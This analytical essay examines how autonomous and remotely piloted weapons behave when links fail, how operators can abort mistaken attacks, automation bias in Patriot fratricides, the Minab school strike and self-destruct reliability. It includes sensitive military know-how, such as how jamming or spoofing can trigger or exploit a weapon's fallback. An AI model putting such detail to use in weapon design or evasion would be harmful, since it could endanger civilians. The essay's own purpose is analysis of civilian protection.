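Just after launch, the munition is close to its own crew, so flying straight on may be safer than turning back over them. During the dive, the right response depends on who chose the target. If an operator selected the vehicle and the link fails three seconds before impact, continuing is usually best, since a late turn could send the munition into a farmhouse. If the software chose the vehicle and the operator was only supervising, losing the link removes the last human check, so the case for keeping the warhead inert is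 much stronger.

The safest response also depends on the weapon's payload and location. An unarmed surveillance drone can fly home over its own troops with little risk, but it may be safer for an armed one to ditch in the sea. Ending a flight over an empty field is reasonable, but doing so over a town could kill people. The weapon needs navigation to tell the field from the town, so a failsafe that depends on location can fail at the same time as navigation.

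### Fire Scout and Shadow

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base. Instead, it flew 20 nautical miles (23 miles) the wrong way and entered restricted airspace near Washington, according to FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010). Operators regained control after about 30 minutes by switching to another ground station, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*.

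The helicopter apparently abandoned its lost-link routine because a command arrived just as the routine was about to start, The Register reports. That left it with no operator control and no fallback. The fleet had already flown more than 1,000 hours, which suggests that this kind of fault can stay hidden for a long time. Testers would probably miss it unless they cut the link at the moment a command arrived. The Navy restricted the aircraft's operations and wrote a software change.

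A US Army Shadow went much further in 2017. The 450-pound surveillance drone, whose radio link reaches about 77 miles, lost contact on 31 January soon after a catapult launched it from Fort Huachuca, Arizona. It flew about 632 miles without control, and a hiker found it in a tree near Denver nine days later, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. The Army had searched near the launch site and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated there.

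The Shadow's software could return it to its launch point after a lost link, so that routine may have failed. While the Army was still investigating, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on uncrewed systems policy, suggested that the drone kept flying on its last heading. The radar track only partly fits this, because it runs east into New Mexico and then turns sharply north. Something therefore changed the drone's course after it lost contact.

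### Armed aircraft with the wrong plan, or none

A Reaper crash in May 2017 shows how a fallback can work exactly as programmed and still destroy the aircraft. The Reaper is a large armed drone, and it stores an "emergency mission", a route to follow if it loses the signal from its operators. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* reconstructs what happened when a distant crew handed one over to the local crew that was due to land it:

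1. The local pilot tried to send a new emergency mission suited to landing. The upload failed, so the aircraft kept the distant crew's route.
2. The local crew switched off the satellite equipment that would have let the distant crew take back control.
3. On final approach, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power, and its signal drowned out the data coming down from the aircraft.
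4. After about a minute, the crew followed procedure and cut their own signal to trigger the emergency mission.
5. The aircraft flew away from the airfield on the old route, which was too long for its remaining fuel, and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew had lost its data.

The pilot recalled seeing the message "Emergency Mission Transmitting", which appears only briefly. It means that the ground station is sending a plan, but the aircraft may not have stored it. A safer design would make the aircraft send back the plan it holds and check the route against its fuel. The crash cost about $10 million and injured nobody. The interference came from a friendly aircraft.

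Other armed drones have failed to return to base. In April 2009, a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile crashed after losing its *return link*, which sends data from the aircraft to the ground (U.S. Air Force, 2009). Searchers found the wreckage the next day. Another Predator lost its return link three weeks later, and nobody had found the crash site by September, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

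That September, operators lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission in Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area because it was about to leave Afghan airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and that an F-15E shot it down after repeated attempts to regain control failed. A brigade with 500 cheap munitions can't count on having a fighter close enough to do this as a last resort.

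The failures in these accounts came from timing, outdated plans and radio interference, and none of the accounts attributes them to a learned component. A weapon with better target recognition would still be exposed to all three problems.

### Drifting towards Romania and Estonia

The war in Ukraine has produced similar failures with live warheads. On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 naval drones near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. It suspects Russian electronic warfare (Popescu, 2026, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*). The drones had been heading east, but by 6:20 the next morning one was floating to the west, in the Romanian port of Constanța.

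The drone's engine was probably running for much of the way towards the coast. Even if the link failed at noon, the drone averaged more than 13 kilometres an hour, much faster than Black Sea currents usually flow. Ukraine's navy said that the drone had drifted, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026), but drift alone is unlikely to explain that speed.

The drones also had self-destruct timers, which ran regardless of where the drones were and which nobody could cancel without a link. Ukraine warned Romania at 9:54, and the drone in the port exploded at 10:27 without hurting anyone, according to the timeline in Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la Constanța* (2026). The timers also destroyed the other three drones, which were outside the port.

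Digi24's *Ucraina a transmis clarificări despre drona care a intrat în Portul Constanța* (2026) reports that Romania then asked Ukraine to program its naval drones to self-detonate in a safe area if they stray towards Romanian interests. The drones would need a way to find their position that still works under jamming. A simpler rule would stop the engine a few minutes after the link fails, which might have kept the drones far out at sea. But it would also let Russia stop an attack by briefly jamming the link.

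An armed drone without a working fallback can endanger whoever finds it. In May 2026, fishermen found a sea drone full of explosives on the Greek island of Lefkada. Investigators suspect a technical failure, according to KiprInform's *Greek investigators probe explosives-laden sea drone found on Lefkada* (2026). Greece says the drone is Ukrainian, which Kyiv denies.

Drones from Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports have repeatedly strayed into neighbouring countries. On 25 March 2026 a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from a port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Others came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about two days (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and the political crisis that followed ended with the prime minister announcing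 her resignation (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Estonia has published the fullest count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered its airspace on 12 days and that six had fallen there, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Finland's armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week in March, the Polish news site Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO* reports. Estonia's 39 drones are only 1.6% of that week's total, and because its count covers nine months,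 the true share must be lower unless many drones went uncounted. Some probably did, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

Officials disagree about the cause. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman said that Russia redirects the drones into the Baltic states, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Estonia's military confirmed heavy jamming and spoofing during that incident, which does not prove that Russia aimed the drone at Estonia. Herem also lists mistakes in setting routes, technical errors and damage from Russian air defences. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, and over that distance an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a drone 17 kilometres off course.

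Routing attacks further from the border needs no new technology, and it leaves a lost drone more room to come down before it reaches another country. Forsal reports that Estonia advised Ukraine to choose other attack corridors.

### Finishing an attack without a link

A drone that depends on a radio link to its operator until impact is easy to stop. CSIS calls this link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them fall or drift off course when jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts it. The link is often most vulnerable at the end of an attack, because the drone descends to where hills and buildings block its signal and gets closer to any jammer that protects the target.

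Ukrainian and Russian designers responded by having software on the drone steer it during the last part of the attack. In the basic version, a pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the video. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds the closest match in each new image, and steers to keep that match in the centre. If the link fails after the pilot marks the vehicle, the drone can still hit it. Under the US definitions, this drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

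The type of drone determines what people approve beforehand. According to CSIS, a typical strike by a small piloted drone involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. If software only finishes the dive, the commander has approved an attack on one visible vehicle, and may have done so seconds before impact. With a long-range drone, planners approve coordinates and a route before launch. At 200 kilometres an hour, a 1,000-kilometre flight takes five hours. An oil terminal will still be there, but a ship may have docked beside it. With a weapon that searches for its own target, the commander approves only an area and a type of object, and nobody has seen the particular vehicle it will hit.

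The best-known estimate, from CSIS senior fellow Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), puts the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70–80%, against 10–20% for those under manual control. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit needs an average of 6.7 manually controlled drones for each hit, of which 5.7 miss, compared with 1.3 autonomous drones, of which 0.3 miss. If these figures are right, letting drones finish attacks with onboard navigation may protect civilians as well as help the mission, because fewer warheads land in unplanned places.

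But the estimate comes from battlefield use, not a controlled trial, and it does not separate harmless misses from attacks on the wrong object. The Ukrainian manufacturer quoted earlier gave a much lower figure for automatic targeting, below half. The two figures may describe different tasks, since following a vehicle that a pilot has marked is easier than finding one. Even so, software following a tank may switch to a bus that passes in front of it, and without a link nobody can correct the error.

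Both armies also protect the link from jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the operator keeps the video and the ability to turn the drone away until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

Designers add navigation sources that don't depend on satellites. Some of Russia's Geran attack drones can compare the ground with stored images, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). This makes them less dependent on signals that Ukraine can disrupt, and so harder to stop, but it could also keep a stray drone out of a neighbouring country.

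### When the enemy triggers the fallback

If a weapon's fallback starts when it loses a radio signal, anyone who can block that signal has some control over the weapon. Jamming can therefore force it to retreat. A false navigation signal can be worse, because a munition trying to return may head for the wrong place. Designers have three main ways to address these problems, each with a drawback.

The first is to compare navigation sources. Besides satellite signals, a munition can estimate its position from its own measured accelerations and turns (*inertial navigation*) or by matching camera images to a map. A monitor can raise an alarm when two estimates differ by more than their normal errors explain:

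$$\lvert p_{1} - p_{2} \rvert > k\sqrt{\sigma_{1}^2 + \sigma_{2}^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two positions, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their typical errors, and $k$ sets how cautious the monitor is. Suppose the satellite position is normally accurate to 5 metres, the inertial estimate has drifted to an error of 100 metres, and $k$ is 3. The alarm then sounds only when the two positions differ by about 300 metres, far more than the 105 metres the drone in the geofence example needed to stop. If a camera can fix the position to within 20 metres by matching the ground below, the limit falls to about 62 metres. But cameras have little to match over open water or fresh snow, and when two sources disagree, the monitor cannot tell which one is wrong. A third source can settle that, but it adds weight and uses more power.

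Designers can also delay the switch to the fallback, so that a brief interruption does not end the mission. A munition flying at 30 metres a second travels 600 metres during a 20-second delay, so it should stay inside its boundary and begin no new attack while it waits. A long delay reduces unnecessary retreats, but if the link really is lost, waiting uses battery that the munition needs to get home.

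Finally, crews can vary the fallback plan's routes, waiting areas and landing points between missions, because an enemy can prepare for munitions that always return the same way. But friendly forces still need to predict what the weapon will do. According to the U.S. Air Force, the Reaper's emergency mission exists partly so that its crew knows where the aircraft is going after a lost link. A changed plan may surprise the brigade's own air defences unless everyone who needs it has received it. The 2017 crash began when one aircraft did not receive the new plan.

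### May a weapon without a link choose a new target?

One side holds that a weapon without a link may finish an approved attack but must not choose new targets. The 2012 US rule took this position, and the HALO Act would restore and extend it. Supporters of this position can point out that a lost link removes the operator just when unfamiliar conditions make the learned component less reliable. ARI adds that enemies will deliberately exploit reliance on autonomy, including with electronic warfare and inputs designed to mislead the AI. If a weapon switches from supervised to unsupervised attack when jammed, the enemy can jam it to remove the supervisor and then present a decoy.

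Opponents of requiring a weapon to hold fire when it loses contact argue that an enemy could then disarm it by jamming. A munition sent to find mobile missile launchers may have to search beyond the range of any reliable link, and nobody can select a launcher before the munition finds it. If the munition must then hold fire, the launchers survive and their missiles may kill people elsewhere. CSIS argues more generally that indefinite caution has consequences of its own, because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems and learning from each engagement.

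The disarmament argument is correct, but the rule would be a serious military handicap only when the weapon must find a target that no person has yet seen. A drone could still hit a vehicle that a pilot had marked, or fly to a port whose coordinates planners had approved, and these uses account for much of the benefit Ukraine has gained. An operator could also mark several vehicles before the link fails, so that the munition has an approved alternative if the first escapes.

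In those cases, the likely error rate matters more than the state of the link. In the original search area near the village, about half of the example network's candidates were civilian vehicles, so continuing to search without an operator would be indefensible in most circumstances. In the smaller area of fields, about 5% were, and on the open sea, with no merchant ships nearby, the figure could be even lower. A commander might reasonably allow the search to continue in either place for a few minutes and a limited number of attacks, provided that the munition can confirm its position. If jamming has also disabled its navigation, it can't determine whether it is over the fields or the village, and the case for letting it choose a target no longer holds.

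## Can a human operator stop a mistaken attack in time?

If the link to the weapon is working, an operator can call off an attack that the software has got wrong, but only by noticing the mistake and getting a command to the weapon before impact. The outcome also depends heavily on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing.

### Approve or veto

The Patriot air-defence system can fire with or without an operator's authorisation. Its crew watches a digital map of the sky on which icons mark each object as friend, foe or unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator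 stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

The operator of a loitering munition sees video from its camera, with a box around the chosen target. In supervised use, the operator can send a *wave-off*, a command to break off the dive. The maker of the American Switchblade advertises this feature. After a wave-off, the munition can climb and circle, giving the operator a second look.

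A useful display would also show the seconds left until impact and whether the munition has acknowledged the last command. Without an acknowledgement, the operator cannot tell whether a wave-off reached the munition.

### Why the munition must check who sent the abort

If a munition obeyed every abort command it received, an enemy with a radio transmitter could protect a tank column by broadcasting one.

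The usual remedy is *authentication*. The ground station and the munition share a secret key. The ground station uses the key to calculate a short code from the command, the munition's serial number and a counter that goes up with each message. The munition repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. An enemy without the key has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing a 64-bit code. The counter stops an enemy from replaying a recorded abort, and the serial number stops one munition's abort from working on the others. Authentication adds very little delay.

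Authentication does not protect abort commands from jamming, and a munition with the wrong key will reject a genuine abort. Designers can make such rejections less likely by giving aborts a backup key that cannot authorise attacks. An enemy who steals the backup key could use it to abort some of the brigade's attacks. Accepting that risk is reasonable near a village but unwise for a ship's defences.

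### A budget of eight seconds

Suppose the brigade buys a faster munition that dives at 50 metres a second. The operator's screen shows that the munition has picked a tractor 400 metres away as its target, which leaves eight seconds before impact. The table subtracts the time each step of an abort takes from those eight seconds. The recognition times come from ARI, which reports that even a basic grasp of a situation takes at least roughly three seconds and that understanding keeps improving until about seven. The other values are assumptions.

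| Step | Quick recognition | Slow recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Operator recognises a tractor | 3 s | 7 s |
| Operator decides and presses the button | 1 s | 1 s |
| Command reaches the munition | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Munition turns far enough away | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| **Left from 8 seconds** | **2 s** | **2 s too late** |

ARI's thresholds are based partly on a laboratory study of automated driving. A tractor in shaky, grainy video may take longer to recognise than a hazard on a road, so the estimates in the quick column are optimistic.

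ARI's proposed five-second minimum for a human decision would just fit in the time available. If recognition and decision together take five seconds, the whole abort takes seven, which leaves one second to spare. A link that delayed the video by 1.5 seconds would use up that second.

The turn takes time because the munition must miss by a safe distance. Turning at three times the force of gravity, it moves about 30 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds, which may not be enough if people are standing around the tractor. Disarming the warhead is quicker, but the munition still hits something at 50 metres a second and leaves explosive behind. Designers could start the dive at 800 metres, which would double the time available, but the tractor would look half as wide on the screen at the start of the dive, and a real armoured vehicle would have longer to escape.

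### One operator, several munitions

An operator has much less time to stop a mistaken attack when watching several munitions at once. Suppose each dive needs four seconds of the operator's attention, three to recognise the vehicle and one to decide. If two dives begin together, the operator can't turn to the second until four seconds have passed, but needed to start checking it within two seconds to stop it in time.

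If 20 munitions begin their dives over 30 seconds, an operator can check at most nine of them, even with no time lost between screens. In the original search area near the village, about half of the network's candidates were civilian vehicles, so five or six of the 11 unchecked munitions would probably hit civilian vehicles.

If the same munitions needed consent to attack, each would circle until the operator had checked its target. Checking them all would take at least 80 seconds, during which an armoured vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres. An overloaded operator in consent mode would therefore let some targets escape, whereas under supervision the operator might not stop an attack on the wrong vehicle in time, and the people in it could be killed or injured.

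### The British Tornado

In the best-documented case, the Tornado shootdown described earlier, the operators had much longer than eight seconds. Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot crew's display showed it as an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

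The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, traces the misclassification to very broad criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's descent matched these criteria. The jet's identification equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification mode, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

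The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI gives less than ten seconds, but the board's figure is more credible because it had the jet's data recorder and witness statements. ARI's five-second minimum would therefore have changed nothing, since the crew already had far longer and needed a reason to doubt the display. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

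According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account suggests that the battery was in automatic mode, in which the crew's role was to decide whether to intervene. US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but counted those rules among the causes.

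### The American F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

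Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), instead attributes the shootdown to two batteries and a command centre that all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered two launches. In this account, the director consented knowingly, relying on reports that looked like independent confirmation, whereas in Hawley's, the director consented unknowingly because the order had a different effect in automatic mode. Adding a human approval step alone would not have fixed either problem.

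The in-flight abort did not save the pilot either. An Army board later concluded that there was enough evidence after launch to end the engagement, and it recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. He does not say how many seconds were available, but he describes ballistic missile engagements in general as too complex and too short for people to control directly.

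### What the reviews found and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the panel confirmed eight interceptions and judged the ninth probable. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. A system that misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile would therefore raise about four false alarms, in addition to the alarms for the nine real missiles.

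The panel found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The panel judged that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

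After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force first took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so this effectively removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army later added oversight to the steps before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It did not make training much longer, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades when events did not go as planned. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure and an identification check after each take-off.

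Hawley does not want to abolish automatic modes. In a mass missile attack, people who had to approve every launch could be overwhelmed, and the missiles would get through. Hawley argues that supervision needs experts who have practised on difficult cases, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A learned component would give such a crew even less basis for judging whether a label was wrong than Patriot's hand-written rules do.

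Warships have the same problem. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American Super Hornets over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose pilots ejected, and missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and found that the ship's captain had low situational awareness.

### How readily do people accept the machine's answer?

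*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The Army had in effect trained Patriot crews to do this. Recent experiments suggest that people without such training are less prone to it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification themselves, then received advice and could change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other (143 and 20 cases, implying totals of roughly 1,600 and 500). In both groups, people rejected correct advice, an error researchers call *algorithm aversion*, significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

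A weapon's operator may make errors more often than these rates suggest. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a munition's operator sees the network's box and label from the start. The experiment also counted only people who followed wrong advice. It did not measure how often people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, which is closer to the situation of an operator watching a munition dive.

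The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. This is encouraging for trained operators, but Patriot crews were also professionals doing their real work. ARI also cites older research in which time pressure made the bias worse, and operators have little time during a dive.

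Aversion to automation also causes errors, because an operator who distrusts the network will call off some valid attacks. One possible remedy for automation bias is to have the operator identify the vehicle before seeing the network's label. There is time for this while a munition circles awaiting consent, but not once it has started to dive.

### The school in Minab

The ability to abort a strike cannot help if everyone involved believes the target is correct. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in Minab. Published death tolls include the figure of at least 168 given earlier, 156 (120 of them children), and more than 150 (at least 123 of them children).

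Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from a neighbouring military base by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

Accounts of what went wrong inside the US military come mostly from unnamed officials. Those who spoke for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) described these failures:

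- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noted changes there as early as 2019, but in a system with no connection to that database.
- Planners used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine.

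The officials do not know whether a review would have raised doubts. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the New York Times found targeting staff had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But satellite images from 2019 should have shown its walls and playground, so either the pictures were older than that or nobody recognised what was in them.

The Pentagon says only that the incident is still under investigation. It had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a senior official said it "does not target civilians". Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike,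 however, it reportedly added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and this has already caught some anomalies.

The public evidence therefore points more strongly to a failure of intelligence and checking than to a failure of AI. If the officials are right about the 2019 note, the military had almost seven years to correct the entry. Nobody watching had any reason to call off the missiles, so even a perfect wave-off command would have gone unused. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks, and that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent these errors.

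### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

US doctrine now anticipates a smaller human role in starting attacks. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised manual on how its forces choose targets. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

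If the armed forces apply this to weapons, an operator's silence will mean permission. Of the 20 diving munitions, 11 would then attack unchecked instead of waiting. The military argument for accepting this is strongest when there are many fast missiles to stop and few friendly aircraft nearby, which is also where Patriot's automatic mode was strongest.

The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It has new material on reducing civilian harm and suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to corroborate a target. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about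 the future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. The manual calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any, leaving those to the overdue revision of the department's autonomy directive.

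## How reliable are self-destruct and deactivation devices?

If neither the software nor an operator stops a munition, the only safeguards left are physical ones such as locks, timers and batteries. They work independently of the AI, so an error in the neural network does not disable them, but they can't correct the error either. A munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank will still arm and explode. These devices mainly protect the launch crew and anyone who later comes near a munition that failed to explode.

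### Safe-and-arm devices

A *safe-and-arm device* keeps a barrier between the sensitive detonator and the main explosive until after launch. The American design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent locks on this barrier, each released by a different effect of launch. In an artillery shell, these effects are often the shock of firing and the spin. A shell that falls off a truck gets a shock but no spin, so one lock still holds. The standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the warhead arms or explodes before the arming sequence starts.

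A small drone takes off gently and does not spin, so its designers have fewer distinctive signals. They can use airspeed, time in the air or distance from the launch point, but wind can imitate the airspeed of flight and a spoofed satellite signal can falsify the distance.

### Torpedoes and test ranges

A torpedo with jammed steering can run in a circle and hit the vessel that fired it. The American submarine *Tang* sank this way in October 1944, killing 78 of the 87 men on board. The usual remedy is an *anti-circular-run device*, which measures how far the torpedo has turned from its launch heading and shuts it down beyond a set angle. Homing torpedoes may also have to travel a minimum distance before they start to search, and depth limits can keep anti-submarine torpedoes away from friendly surface ships.

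A limit on heading would not suit a loitering munition, which normally flies in circles. Its designers could instead set a minimum distance from the launch crew, but this limit would work only if the munition had reliable navigation.

On test ranges, a *flight termination system* lets a safety officer end a flight that goes wrong. It has its own receiver and battery, and it cuts the engine, forces the aircraft into a dive or sets off a small charge. American ranges aim for at least 99.9% reliability. Some systems also end the flight if the safety signal disappears. This is sensible over an empty range, but in combat it would let an enemy bring down every munition by jamming the signal. Missile makers often fit the system in the space that the warhead occupies in combat, so the fielded weapon lacks a safeguard that the tested one had.

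### What the mines protocol demands of a backup

The United Nations' 1996 mines protocol, *Amended Protocol II*, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days, and allows at most one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. The rule is looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, plus a backup, only "to the extent feasible", according to the treaty text in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva.

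Together, the two figures for anti-personnel mines determine how good the backup must be. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and the backup fails on a share $q$ of those, then

$$0.10 \times q \leq 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad q \leq 0.01$$

In a batch of 1,000 mines, 100 may fail to self-destruct, and the backup must disable 99 of them. If the backup fails independently of the self-destruct device, a 1% failure rate for the backup is good enough.

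Now suppose that a fifth of the self-destruct failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as damage on landing. The share of mines that stay live becomes

$$0.10 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01) = 0.0208$$

About 2% of the mines, or 21 in the batch, are still live after 120 days, when the limit is one. Improving the backup would hardly help, because 20 of the 21 are live due to the shared cause. To meet the limit with a 10% self-destruct failure rate, designers must ensure that shared causes account for fewer than one in 100 self-destruct failures.

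Battery exhaustion can be a good backup to a self-destruct timer because the most obvious fault they share, a battery that is dead from the start, also stops an electrically fired mine from working. This does not help if the fuze is mechanical or contains a crystal that generates voltage when struck. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, which a fire could set off.

### The M85 bomblet

The best evidence on self-destruction in combat concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet with no AI. One common artillery shell scatters 49 of them over a target. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 because older American bomblets failed so often, and many experts considered it the most reliable of its kind. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, explain how it should work:

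1. The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground and throws out the spinning bomblets.
2. The spin pulls a locking pin clear, while a ribbon trailing in the air unscrews the striker.
3. A slide moves the detonator into line with the main charge. This arms the bomblet and lights a slow-burning delay.
4. On landing, the striker hits the detonator.
5. If that does not work, the delay should fire the same detonator, normally five to seven seconds after landing.

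The backup therefore depends on the same arming steps and detonator as the main fuze. If the ribbon tears off or the slide jams, neither the backup nor the main fuze can work. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before the bomblet is armed.

Manufacturers and governments claimed very low failure rates. Israel Military Industries gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. A *dud* is a munition that has failed to explode, and this figure left out duds that had never armed. British acceptance tests found an overall failure rate of 0.74%, which British commanders assumed when they fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003. A British minister later gave an average of about 2% across all test firings, in an answer reprinted in Battlespace's *Parliamentary Questions* (2007).

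Israel then used the M85 in southern Lebanon in 2006. King, a former bomb disposal officer, investigated what remained with Dullum, who worked for Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern, who worked for the mine clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid. They confirmed 19 places where self-destructing M85s had landed and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a trained team searched the surface and then used detectors to search the top 20 centimetres of soil. The researchers used empty casings, base parts and craters to work out how many shells had opened at a site, and gave a failure rate only for the three sites where they could establish that number.

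| Where | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British acceptance tests | 2,940 | 22 | 0.7% |
| British stock tested in Norway, 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stock tested in Norway, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Lebanon, first site | 196 at most | 19 at least | 9.6% at least |
| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.6% |
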